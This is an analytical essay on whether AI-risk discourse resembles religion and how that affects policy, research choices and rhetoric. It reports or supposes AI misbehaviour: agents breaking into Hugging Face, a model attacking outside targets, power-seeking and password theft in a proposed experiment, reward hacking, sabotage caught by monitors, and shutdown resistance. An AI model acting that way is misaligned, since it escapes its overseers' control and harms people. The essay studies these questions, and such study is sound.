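Policymakers rarely have time to assess the technical argument, so they rely more than researchers do on who is speaking and what else is in the news. In March 2023, people in the White House briefing room laughed when a reporter quoted Yudkowsky's warning that everyone on Earth would die. The newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective reported at the time that the reaction there had become serious within about two months. It attributed the change to a leap forward in AI itself, giving the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released about two weeks before the laughter.

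Amodei's argument would predict the laughter. The rest of the story is harder to explain that way, because the warning became no less extreme in those two months. During that time, Hinton left Google and many leading scientists signed the statement about extinction, which gave officials reasons to listen that didn't depend on Yudkowsky. His bluntness may also be why the subject was raised at all.

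Guarded language has also affected legislators. Amodei has told them that the "abstract and distant nature of long-term risks" makes those risks hard to address through policy, and that it may be best to practice on nearer ones first. Yet he thinks powerful AI could be one or two years away. A senator who heard only "abstract and distant" would have thought the risks less urgent than Amodei does.

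Plainly worded bills have also struggled. California's SB 1047 would have required the developers of the most expensive AI models to plan for and test against catastrophic harm, but the governor vetoed it in 2024 after heavy opposition from the industry. Mowshowitz, who thinks the bill was narrowly targeted, says that Anthropic used its argument for minimal intervention against the bill. But California and New York have since passed SB 53 and RAISE, which Amodei welcomes and which exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Their passage suggests that the gridlock isn't total, and that the size and cost of a proposal matter a good deal to its chances.

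Opponents of regulation still use the religious label. In September 2026 Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data and AI software to the US military, spoke of a "doomsday cult" in the argument over AI risk. Politicians who would rather not regulate can use such a phrase to dismiss a witness without examining the testimony. Sankar's company stands to gain from light regulation, though that doesn't show he is wrong.

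In the same month, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI could kill all humans. He showed none of the restraint that Amodei, his former chief executive, recommends, and the press covered his departure. Sankar's case could be used to argue that doom-laden language invites ridicule, and Coxon's that it gets people to listen.

Neither conclusion follows. Coxon's warning came weeks after METR had reported on the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, so journalists already had a reason to write about dangerous AI. He was also an insider who had given up a job at one of the leading companies. People tend to believe a warning when the speaker has given something up to make it, so a mildly worded resignation might have worked just as well. Press coverage also shows only attention, since a story can reach millions of readers without changing their opinions or their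 representatives' votes.

Sankar's remark has the corresponding problem. Opponents of regulation had called AI safety a cult for years, while governments' concern about AI rose and fell. If they used the label about as often throughout, it can't explain the changes in policy. His listeners may also have agreed with him before he spoke, in which case the phrase didn't persuade them. To test whether the accusation persuades anyone, a researcher would have to show undecided legislators or their staff the same testimony with and without it, then ask how they would vote.

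## Effects on which technical problems are studied

Religious patterns could influence which problems AI safety researchers choose, even without changing anyone's opinion of the field. Three assumptions in the debate closely resemble theological ideas: an all-powerful superintelligence resembles an omnipotent God, a single decisive moment resembles judgement day, and a perfectly aligned system that settles every question resembles the millennium. It would be hard to prove that anyone picked a research problem for theological reasons, but it is easier to restate each assumption without the religious imagery and check whether the problem is still worth studying.

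### An all-powerful optimiser

Moynihan describes the "paperclip maximiser" as the modern counterpart of Ockham's God. It is an imagined superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, and it turns everything, including people, into them.

Technical writing often introduces near-omnipotence by defining superintelligence as far better than people at almost everything. Swoboda and colleagues doubt several proposed safeguards, such as the system's dependence on people for electricity and chips, because such a system would probably find a way around them. But planning better than people doesn't by itself produce a chip factory, which takes years to build. Mowshowitz assumes even more, expecting copies of an advanced AI to be "essentially perfectly coordinated" and a sufficiently advanced one to "effectively act optimally".

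The argument that AI is dangerous rests on a much weaker assumption than omnipotence. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* argues that AI could threaten humanity's existence without being superintelligent or even reaching human level. Amodei asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million people who are each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and can take ten actions for every one of ours. He allows that the response time of the physical world might slow such systems down, but they would be alarming even with that limit.

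Treating an AI system as omnipotent affects which research looks worthwhile. Monitoring and off switches would be useless against an all-powerful system, so researchers could only try to give it the right values before anyone turned it on. If the system has limits, a monitor that catches 90% of sabotage attempts is very useful. A plan that needed three undetected steps would succeed once in a thousand tries if the monitor's misses were independent. A clever system would look for a blind spot it could use every time, so the real success rate would be higher, but researchers can work on blind spots.

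### One decisive moment

Swoboda and colleagues write that if superintelligent AI does pose existential risks, humanity probably gets only one chance to respond correctly. The technical reason is that engineers usually learn from failures, and nobody can learn from one that kills everyone or permanently removes human control. Tests can't fully replace that experience. Amodei says that models behave differently in different circumstances, so a problem could arise in training and stay hidden during testing. Harlan Stewart, a critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, objects to people who predict superhuman minds within a few years but also suggest there is enough time for trial and error.

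The argument holds for any irreversible failure, but it doesn't require a single decisive moment. If each of ten successive generations of AI had a 2% chance of an irreversible failure, the total risk would be about 18%, spread over all ten. Between generations, researchers could learn from smaller failures, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. In the gradual loss of control that Hanson and Christiano describe, there might be no decisive moment, and the result could be just as permanent.

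Researchers who expect one decisive moment have a reason to prefer theory, because experiments on weaker systems can't settle what the decisive system will do. Those who expect a series of risky steps have more reason to experiment on existing models and see how well the lessons carry over. They can measure this by taking a safety method that works on one generation of models and trying it unchanged on the next.

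### A final answer to every question

Alignment research does not need the millennial hope of a system that settles everything permanently, as long as people can correct the systems they build. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for AI agents, includes the problem of designing an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruption. Such an agent could be mistaken about human values and still be fairly safe, because people could stop it.

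The larger hope faces problems even without the comparison to the millennium. Developers have to choose between people's goals, interests, preferences and values, which can conflict. Disadvantaged people may also have learned to want less than would be good for them. Bristow and colleagues point out that the word "alignment" suggests instead that there are two well-defined things to line up.

Combining many people's preferences raises mathematical problems too. For example, a third of people might prefer policy A to B to C, another third B to C to A, and the rest C to A to B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Even a superintelligence that knew everyone's wishes perfectly couldn't find a policy that beats both others in a majority vote. Somebody would have to choose a different rule, and people could reasonably disagree about which rule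 to use as well.

This assumption fails, but the third step of the risk argument doesn't depend on it. Without the assumption, researchers have less reason to search for humanity's true and final values, and more reason to work on how to keep systems correctable and who should have the authority to correct them.

### The 2026 dispute over single-goal AI

The paperclip maximiser is also central to a dispute about whether AI systems are likely to seek power. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei reconstructs the pessimists' argument roughly as follows. Developers train a model on many different tasks. Gaining power helps with most of them, so the model learns to seek power in general, and then does so in the real world at humanity's expense.

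Amodei objects that this assumes a model is "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and chooses whichever action best serves it. He says that Anthropic's researchers have found models to be far more psychologically complex. A model first learns from a vast amount of human writing, where it picks up many humanlike characters, or "personas", and their motives. Later training seems mainly to select among these personas, and it can teach the model how to do a task as well as what to achieve.

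He still thinks misalignment is a real danger. A model might learn to rebel from science fiction, or decide that people deserve extermination for eating animals. It might also have a power-hungry personality without having calculated that power would be useful. But he rejects the idea that theory alone shows catastrophe to be inevitable or even probable.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, called Amodei's description of the argument a common misconception. Yudkowsky said that he and others had talked about a superintelligence with one goal because that case is easier to explain. He said that a superintelligence that wanted both paperclips and staples, or a hundred different things, would lead to exactly the same results. Mowshowitz added that power is useful for any goal it doesn't directly contradict.

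According to *Paperclip maximizer*, a reference page on the thought experiment, many readers mistook it for a story about an AI that someone had told to make paperclips. Yudkowsky has since said that he meant an AI whose makers wanted it to have some other goal. The misreading suggests that researchers should write better instructions, while the intended lesson is that they should find out what a trained system has actually learned.

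A small example shows the scope of Yudkowsky's reply. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for finishing a report, and stealing a password would raise its chance of finishing from 60% to 90%. The theft is worth 3 expected points. If the agent has five such goals and the password helps equally with each, the theft is worth 15 points, so having more goals doesn't discourage it. But if the agent also loses 20 points for breaking a rule, it won't steal.

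Yudkowsky is therefore right that the number of goals isn't what matters. As in Thorstad's bank example, it matters whether the theft would violate one of them. Yudkowsky thinks an uncontrolled set of goals has almost no chance of including the right human values, and that training on human writing raises this chance without making it high. Amodei's evidence about personas suggests the chance could be much higher than Yudkowsky thinks.

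The reply also doesn't address Amodei's point about how models pursue their goals. The agent in the example weighs the penalty for breaking a rule against the gain. With seven goals, the theft would be worth 21 points, and the agent would steal after all. An honest person doesn't usually make this calculation. Mowshowitz answers that a system guided by virtues or rules would also conclude that it is good to become more powerful, and that the psychological complexity will disappear as systems improve. He is predicting how future systems will behave, while Amodei's evidence comes from existing ones.

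Byrnes (2026), in *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate*, sees merit in both positions but finds strong reasons to expect superintelligence to be ruthless unless someone invents new alignment techniques. A reader of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, an essay defending that expectation, suggested an outcome in between. Models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards results, might become consequentialists but keep human-like goals because they began by imitating people.

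### An experiment that could separate the two views

Researchers could vary both the number of goals and the way a model learns to pursue them by training four versions of one base model. Two would have a single goal and two would have twenty, none of them about rules or permissions. In each pair, one version would get rewards only for results, while the other would first learn to act like a conscientious professional.

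All four models would then do office tasks in which they come across a password they have no permission to use. The password would help with half the tasks. It would be useless in the rest, so those tasks would show how often a model takes it by mistake or out of habit.

| Change | What Yudkowsky's view implies | What Amodei's view implies |
|---|---|---|
| From one goal to twenty | No change in thefts | Fewer thefts, if the goals are varied and humanlike |
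| From a useless password to a useful one | Many more thefts in all four versions | Many more mainly in versions rewarded only for results |
| From results-only training to professional training | A reduction that shrinks as models become more capable | A large reduction that lasts |

The researchers would need about 700 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between theft rates of 10% and 15%. The models would also have to be unable to tell the tasks from real work.

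One round of the experiment wouldn't settle the dispute, because Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz are mainly talking about systems more capable than today's. The researchers would have to repeat it on each new generation. Mowshowitz's prediction would gain support if professional training prevented less theft each time, and he would have reason to reconsider if it kept working as well over several generations. The UK test in which GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets more often than an older model fits his prediction, but the two models differed in many ways besides capability.

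### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

Ten years before this dispute, Amodei had helped to write a research agenda that left extreme scenarios out on purpose. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, argued that people could discuss accidents productively without bringing in superintelligence. They thought that bringing it in could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design, and illustrated five kinds with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

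- **Negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route.
- **Reward hacking:** its reward depends on seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight:** it can't ask people about every object, so it might throw away someone's phone.
- **Safe exploration:** while trying out ways to mop, it puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- **Distributional shift:** it uses methods it learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

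This let researchers see exactly how a proposed solution fails. To prevent side effects, a designer might penalise the robot for any change in the room since the start. But the robot would then resist every change, including those made by people. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing. That is better, but doing nothing isn't safe if the robot is holding a heavy box.

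Researchers also tried to measure power. One measure, "empowerment", is the maximum amount of information, in bits, that an agent's possible actions can carry about its future situation. A designer could penalise an agent for having too much empowerment. But Amodei and colleagues noticed that a button that cuts off electricity to a million homes adds only one bit, because the agent can only press it or not. An engineer can try to fix a known fault in a measure more easily than one in a general warning about power.

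Other researchers took up the agenda. *AI Safety Gridworlds* turned several of its problems into simple environments, some of which score the agent on a measure it can't see. Sodhani (2018) wrote that the 2016 paper was still one of the most important on AI safety, though he was writing for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) acknowledged that a "futurist community", including MIRI, had already studied some of the same issues more philosophically. One was wireheading, a form of reward hacking in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal. So at least one problem studied by people whom critics call apocalyptic became an ordinary engineering problem that could be explained without extreme scenarios. But leaving those scenarios out also meant that the paper mentioned an AI's possible resistance to shutdown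 only in passing, although that problem becomes more important as systems become more capable.

Other critics think the agenda was still too abstract. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares three of the agenda's problems with real failures. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona while its operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers already had a way to check on operators but rarely used it, so the absence of supervision was not just a technical problem. US investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the driver could have overridden the system but had come to rely on it too much.

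Raji and Dobbe's third case is an IBM system for recommending cancer treatment, on which a cancer centre in Houston spent $62 million over five years. Privacy laws kept patient records out of its training, so it learned from guidelines and journals, and no doctor became confident enough to use it on patients. Raji and Dobbe conclude that AI safety concentrates on the developer's control over the system and neglects everyday engineering, the underpaid workers who label data, and the people who have to live with the results.

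Amodei and colleagues listed privacy, fairness and policy as related problems and said they strongly supported work on them. That doesn't answer the criticism about Uber, because a better monitoring tool does little good if managers ignore it. Apocalyptic thinking can't explain this gap, since Amodei and colleagues deliberately left the apocalypse out of their agenda. The gap is more likely due to engineers' habit of looking first for faults in the machine.

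### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics who compare concern about AI risk to religion sometimes also object to which risks get attention. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on public discussion of risk, quotes a Washington Post story in which critics say that claims about AI and extinction "sound closer to a religion than research" and complain that believers obsess over one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others.

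Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument with two premises. One is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The other is that these effects distract from the harm AI does now.

Swoboda and colleagues find little support for either claim. California's governor signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes but vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risk. Google took an image generator offline in 2024 because its pictures were biased and historically inaccurate, which suggests that companies respond to present harms that damage their brands. Searches for AI ethics and funding for organisations that work on it also grew or held steady. Swoboda and colleagues accept that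 some trade-offs are possible, since removing bias from training data might do nothing to prevent extinction.

This evidence suggests that attention to present harms didn't fall, but the critics claim that it would have been higher without talk of extinction. If attention grew by 20% but would otherwise have grown by 40%, extinction talk did distract people. One of the paper's authors also works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in the answer.

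Experiments can supply the missing comparison. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI's existential risks. Others read about its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers.

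Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows how the ratings changed after people read about existential risks. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, so "significant" here means significant after correcting for that many tests.

| Rating | Earlier study | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
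| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28, significant (Study 1) | +0.25, significant |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18, significant (Study 1) | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36, not significant (Study 2) | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42, borderline (Study 2) | +0.11, not significant |

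Only the fall of 0.42 in Study 2 looks like distraction. Its corrected p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, and Study 3 didn't reproduce it. The 95% confidence interval calculated from Study 3's p-value is roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 is unlikely, but a small one is still possible. In Study 3, every group also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

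A single set of headlines can't show the effect of months of news coverage. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, overstates the result when it says the study shows that the distraction claim "simply is not true". In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes said more cautiously that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems. She has no obvious bias towards people who fear extinction, since she referred to "sci-fi doom" when announcing the result.

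### Funding and researchers' time

People can become more worried about two dangers at once, but money and time spent on one can't also be spent on the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, says that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against the idea that concern about one danger distracts individuals from another. The result doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

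Bristow and colleagues report that people who work on present harms think alignment researchers have been better at recruiting students and getting sympathetic people into influential positions. Some on the alignment side deny that there is any imbalance in resources. Comparing the two budgets wouldn't settle this, because it also matters where the money would otherwise have gone. A $100 million donation to alignment takes nothing from work on biased algorithms if the donor would otherwise have given the money to pandemic prevention. But if a university has one post in AI and society and gives it to someone who studies extinction, that post is no longer open to a researcher on present harms.

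Investigators could get similar evidence about time by asking new alignment researchers what they worked on before and which other jobs they seriously considered. If most would have gone into physics or finance, alignment has grown without taking many people from AI ethics. The career advice and prizes that Ahmed and her colleagues describe could well steer newcomers towards work on extinction risk, but they didn't count how many people were diverted or from what work.

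The image of a godlike machine may also have distracted people who study existential risk from part of their own subject. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) complained that these researchers rarely, if ever, discussed how existing systems could contribute to a catastrophe, because many of their scenarios assumed AI at human level or above. The complaint is less true now that researchers routinely test existing agents for dangerous behaviour.

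Some projects also address both present harms and the risk of extinction. A hiring program that misjudges people unlike those in its training data has a problem with distributional shift, and so does an agent that behaves well in tests and badly after release. Work on a method that helped with both wouldn't take time away from either. Investigators could sort a sample of grants by whether they address present harms, extinction or both. A larger share of grants addressing both would mean the two kinds of work compete less for money.

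## Religious and moral language used on purpose

Someone who wants a law or a treaty, unlike a scientist seeking a research grant, has to convince millions of people who will never read a technical paper. Surveys suggest that more than 80% of the world's people are religious to some degree. Some people who warn about AI therefore use religious language deliberately, as do some who oppose regulating it.

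### What religious language can add

The simplest argument for using religious and moral language deliberately is that it reaches more people. In a 2019 survey of effective altruists, 86% said they were atheist, agnostic or non-religious. Many of the people who have thought longest about AI risk are therefore less religious than most of the people they need to persuade.

Religious traditions also have a vocabulary for duties that don't depend on a forecast. Suppose an executive thinks a new system has a 1% chance of killing everyone and a good chance of curing cancer. A cost-benefit analysis might justify building it at 1% but not at 5%. Someone who believes the executive has no right to gamble with other people's lives will refuse at either figure. A company can't overcome that refusal by producing a lower estimate, but sound evidence that the risk is lower won't change it either.

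Secular philosophers can defend the same duty by appealing to consent, so the argument doesn't depend on religion. But churches also have schools, newspapers, diplomats and weekly meetings, and AI researchers can't speak for any of them.

### Geoffrey Miller's talk to national conservatives

Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, deliberately used religious language in a speech at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington in September 2025. About 1,200 people had registered, including Trump administration staff, and Miller thought most would call themselves Christian. In the speech, which he posted on LessWrong as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025), he calls superintelligence a "false god" that would be ruinous for human survival, education, work, marriage and religion.

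Miller asked for an immediate worldwide end to superintelligence development, enforced through regulation and treaties. He also wanted a campaign to label the technology evil and ostracise the people building it, whom he called traitors to the nation and "apostates to our faith". Miller has described himself as an atheist, so unless his views have changed, he was referring to his audience's faith.

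Miller also made technical claims in the talk. He said that reading out the trillion or more connection weights of a leading model would take a person about 130,000 years, which is correct if each weight takes about four seconds. His claim that we have no idea how these models really work is too strong, because researchers can already identify some of the concepts a model uses and change its behaviour by adjusting them. He also distinguished superintelligence from narrow AI built for a single job, and mentioned that he advises a company that uses narrow AI for matchmaking.

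His claim about the race with China matters more. Miller compared it to two players racing off the same cliff, and said that neither would be tempted to break a global ban once both understood the danger. Whether that is true depends on how dangerous each government thinks superintelligence is. Suppose a government values being the only one to build it at 100 points, a shared halt at 0 and extinction at −1,000. If the other side keeps to the ban, the value of secretly breaking it is:

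100 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p

Here p is the chance that the system kills everyone. A government expects to gain from cheating whenever it puts p below about 9%. At 5% it expects to gain 45 points, and at 20% it expects to lose 120. So the ban could hold if both governments shared Miller's estimate, which is well over 50%, but a mildly worried government would still be tempted to cheat. Miller also told his audience that the head of every major AI company has warned of a serious risk of extinction, yet those companies were still racing.

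Moral stigma could help, because a government would gain less by building superintelligence if voters thought it was monstrous. If the prize fell from 100 points to 40, a government would gain from cheating only when p was below about 4%.

In the comments on LessWrong, Kaj Sotala said he had expected to strongly upvote the post because he liked the idea of speaking to conservatives in language they value. But he thought Miller had demonised much of the AI safety community, partly by naming rationalists among the enemies of religion. In Sotala's view, anyone convinced by the talk would then discount the people who had worked hardest to understand the problem. Miller replied that regulation and treaties would not be enough and that stigma is "the main lever of social power that we have". He saw no prospect of technical safety work slowing the companies down, and thought it often just made them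 look responsible.

Miller may be right that stigma would slow AI companies sooner than research would, but that doesn't answer Sotala's point. A treaty would need inspectors who knew what to look for, and Miller's listeners would have learned to distrust many of the people who could train those inspectors.

### A religious objection to alignment research

Another objection is based on a literal reading of "alignment". If researchers want AI to serve human values, and many people's most important values are religious, researchers have to deal with religion, which they seldom mention. About 5.9 billion people are Christian, Muslim, Hindu or Buddhist, and some of their aims are hard to turn into a training signal. A devout Christian may care more about reaching heaven than about anything in this life, but researchers can't observe which advice helped people get there. A Buddhist may be trying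 to give up attachment to preferences, so preference data may be a poor guide to what that person values.

This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes an AI will learn humanity's final values and carry them out, but a smaller one for alignment in the ordinary sense. A Muslim who asks for a reminder of prayer times can tell whether it came, and sending it doesn't require an answer about what happens after death.

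A system could also respect faith too much. If it learned that users value their beliefs, it might shield those beliefs from doubt and stop people from changing their minds. Developers can test for this by having a self-described devout user ask for the best arguments against their religion and checking whether the answer is honest. In this case, thinking about religion produces a new technical question.

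### Popes and pastors

Pope Leo XIV, elected in May 2025, said that year that AI poses "new challenges for the defense of human dignity, justice, and labor". The theme of his first encyclical, a formal letter on Catholic teaching, is "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence", according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). Leo signed the encyclical on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, which defended workers during the Industrial Revolution.

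The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope elevates AI ethics to a religious imperative with first encyclical* (2026) compares the letter to what Pope Francis did for climate change a decade earlier. According to the US bishops' conference report *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026), the Pope asked the world to "disarm" AI. The slogan could mean banning weapons that choose their own targets or ending the rivalry between companies, and a government would need a different agreement for each. The report also includes the statement that the Church brings "a wisdom concerning the human", including the belief that every person is irreplaceable. Engineers can't test that belief, but they can use it to decide whom a safe system should protect.

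Vatican texts sometimes go further into technical matters. *Antiqua et Nova*, a note that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025 under Pope Francis, discusses autonomous weapons and repeats a concern raised by some researchers that such weapons could act in ways that threaten the survival of humanity. The note therefore identifies a kind of system and the harm it might do.

In May 2025 two American evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote an open letter to President Trump. They supported the rapid development of AI tools that cure diseases and solve practical problems, but opposed autonomous machines smarter than people that nobody knows how to control. Their distinction is clearer than much secular talk about "AI", and an engineer could dispute it by arguing that the most useful medical tools will need to act on their own.

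Religious leaders also get access that campaigners rarely have. For nearly a decade the Vatican has talked with executives from firms such as Google and LinkedIn in meetings called the Minerva Dialogues. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the presentation of the encyclical. He is known for his research on what happens inside neural networks, so he could have corrected technical mistakes. But a company gains respectability by appearing beside a pope, whether or not it changes anything. The companies' later decisions would be better evidence of the Church's influence than their attendance.

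### Peter Thiel's Antichrist

Opponents of regulation can use the same scriptures. In September and October 2025, Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded Palantir, gave four private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, the deceiver whom many Christians expect to rule before the end of the world. Gizmodo reports that, in a recording of the first lecture, Thiel said the 21st-century Antichrist is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". His examples were "someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky, whose work Thiel once helped fund. SpaceDaily's *Tech billionaire Thiel says Greta Thunberg servant of 'Antichrist'* (2025) reports that he called critics of AI "legionnaires of the Antichrist".

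Thiel's argument makes sense without the theology. He thinks that when technology stagnates, people fight over a fixed stock of resources, and that AI is the only technology likely to bring much growth soon. He also fears that people frightened of AI, pandemics and nuclear war will accept a world government to protect them, and that this government will be totalitarian. He concludes that people should accept more risk from new technology.

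The fear of world government is the part of Thiel's argument that is easiest to check against history. Inspectors have checked compliance with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty since the 1970s without any world government, though a few countries obtained bombs anyway. Thiel could reply that an AI project is easier to hide than a uranium plant, so a ban on AI would need far more surveillance. Whether it would is a technical question about chips, electricity and inspection that researchers can study.

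The theology makes the argument harder to test. In the version Fortune (2026) described in July, the Antichrist wins people over by promising to manage civilisation's dangers for them, rather than persecuting Christians openly. This version is modelled on a story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, in which the Antichrist promises peace. A harsh regulator would then look like a tyrant and a mild, popular one like the Antichrist, so nothing a regulator did could count in its favour.

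Miller accuses the people building superintelligence of worshipping a false god, while Thiel accuses the people who want to stop them of serving the Antichrist. A Christian persuaded by both men's theology still wouldn't know whether to support a ban.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

People who hear their opponents described as traitors or servants of the Antichrist might think violence against those opponents is justified. *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) argues that people who believe the end is near tolerate more risk and may think ordinary moral rules no longer apply. Abrams cites Islamic State, which used an apocalyptic vision to justify its brutality, and the April 2026 attack on Altman's home.

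At about 4 a.m. on 10 April, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house in San Francisco and set an exterior gate on fire. About an hour later, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly threatening to burn down the building. Nobody was hurt. Federal prosecutors allege that he travelled from Texas to kill the head of an AI company, according to the Justice Department's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). He also faces state charges, including the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard, and pleaded not guilty to them on 5 May.

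Officials say that Moreno-Gama's writings described AI as a danger to humanity, warned of "impending extinction" and threatened AI executives. They also quote him as writing that if he was going to advocate killing, he had to "lead by example", according to Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026). In a January podcast interview, he had called himself an "AI safetyist" and cited Yudkowsky's influence. Religion News Service adds that he mused about violence against technology leaders on an anti-AI server on the chat platform Discord. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, said that he had no role in the group but had posted about 34 messages on its Discord forum. The group said that none explicitly called for violence, though someone had flagged one as "ambiguous".

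His public defender, Diamond Ward, says he had publicly supported peaceful measures against the danger of AI and acted because of a mental health crisis, according to América TeVé's *Hombre acusado de atacar la casa del CEO de OpenAI*. His parents said his mental health problems were recent. Rodríguez (2026), in *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, reports that Ward later described his condition at the time as acute psychosis. On 8 July the court heard that his diagnosis would qualify him for diversion, in which treatment can replace prosecution, but that Ward was not pursuing it for the time being. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

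*Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June police were still investigating whether Moreno-Gama had help, and were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout. The US Attorney, Craig Missakian, said he would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama meant to change public policy or coerce officials (ABC News, 2026). The report that Newsmax carried omitted this condition.

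### Who was blamed

Andreessen posted his remark about an "apocalypse cult" on X on the day of the attack. He wrote that its proselytizers "bear moral and legal responsibility" for their followers' violence, and added a photograph of Charles Manson, the cult leader whose followers murdered several people in 1969.

The comparison with Manson is poor. Manson sent his followers to kill, while Yudkowsky condemned the attack and insisted that "only law can prevent extinction". The argument for AI risk implies the same, because if any company could build a fatal system, killing one executive would leave the danger in place. The legal claim is weak too. Since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), American law has protected even speech that advocates violence, unless the speaker means to incite imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Saying that superintelligence would kill everyone falls far short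 of incitement.

Moral responsibility is more debatable. A speaker who can foresee that a few listeners may turn violent has some duty to discourage them, as Yudkowsky did. If speakers are also to blame for what their listeners do despite such warnings, then Thiel would be to blame if someone attacked a supposed legionnaire of the Antichrist.

Altman responded more generously than Andreessen. In a blog post quoted in SFist's *Young Man Who Allegedly Came From Texas to Kill Sam Altman* (2026), he wrote that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives". But he also called fear about AI "justified", welcomed good-faith criticism and asked everyone to de-escalate.

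### What one attack can show about rhetoric

Abrams says that Moreno-Gama attacked Altman in April because he believed AI would probably end the human race. No court has established this. If he did it, his beliefs and his illness could both have contributed, and nobody can test whether different rhetoric would have prevented the attack.

Abrams also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times. Almost none of those roughly 100 million adults attack anyone, so the belief does very little to predict who will become violent. Even so, rhetoric that reaches millions could lead a handful of people to violence. Suppose a plain warning leads one listener in ten million to commit an attack, and a warning that calls developers evil leads two. In an audience of 30 million, the plain warning would lead to three attacks and the other to six. Three extra attacks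 would be terrible, but nobody could detect the difference from a single case. Investigators would have to compare many attackers with similar people who heard the same messages and did nothing.

The attack is even weaker evidence against religious language. "Impending extinction" is a secular idea, and someone could reach it from the five-step argument without hearing AI called a false god. Religion can also restrain people. A believer may treat the commandment against murder as absolute, whereas someone who only counts lives might decide that killing one person is justified if it saves eight billion. The Zizians feared AI and became dangerous without a conventional religion.

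### Mobilising people and informing them

Miller judged his talk a success because it led to good questions, conversations and interviews with conservative media, which are signs of attention. He would have to know how many listeners went on to press for a ban to tell whether the talk mobilised anyone. Finding out whether it improved technical discussion would mean asking them which systems they wanted to ban, how those systems could do harm and what evidence would change their minds.

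A talk can win support for a ban on superintelligence without improving listeners' understanding of the technology. Suppose that 300 of 1,200 listeners support a ban beforehand, and 100 of those supporters can explain how superintelligence differs from a chatbot. Afterwards, 600 support the ban, and only the same 100 can explain the difference. Nobody knows less than before, but the share of supporters who understand what they want to ban has fallen from 33% to 17%.

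Supporters of a simple demand may not need to understand the technical argument, just as most people who support clean-water laws couldn't explain the chemistry. Their understanding matters more once legislators have to decide which systems a law covers. Miller said many people seem "weirdly unconcerned" about extinction, so he spent most of his talk on education, work, marriage and religion. A politician could satisfy many of the people Miller persuaded by restricting AI girlfriends and cheating in colleges, without restricting the agents that might escape human control.

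Moral language can also make the discussion worse. A campaigner who has called developers evil will find it awkward to admit that one of their safety methods works. An engineer who finds a dangerous fault in a company's model has less reason to tell people who regard the engineer as a traitor, and outsiders may have no other way to learn of it.

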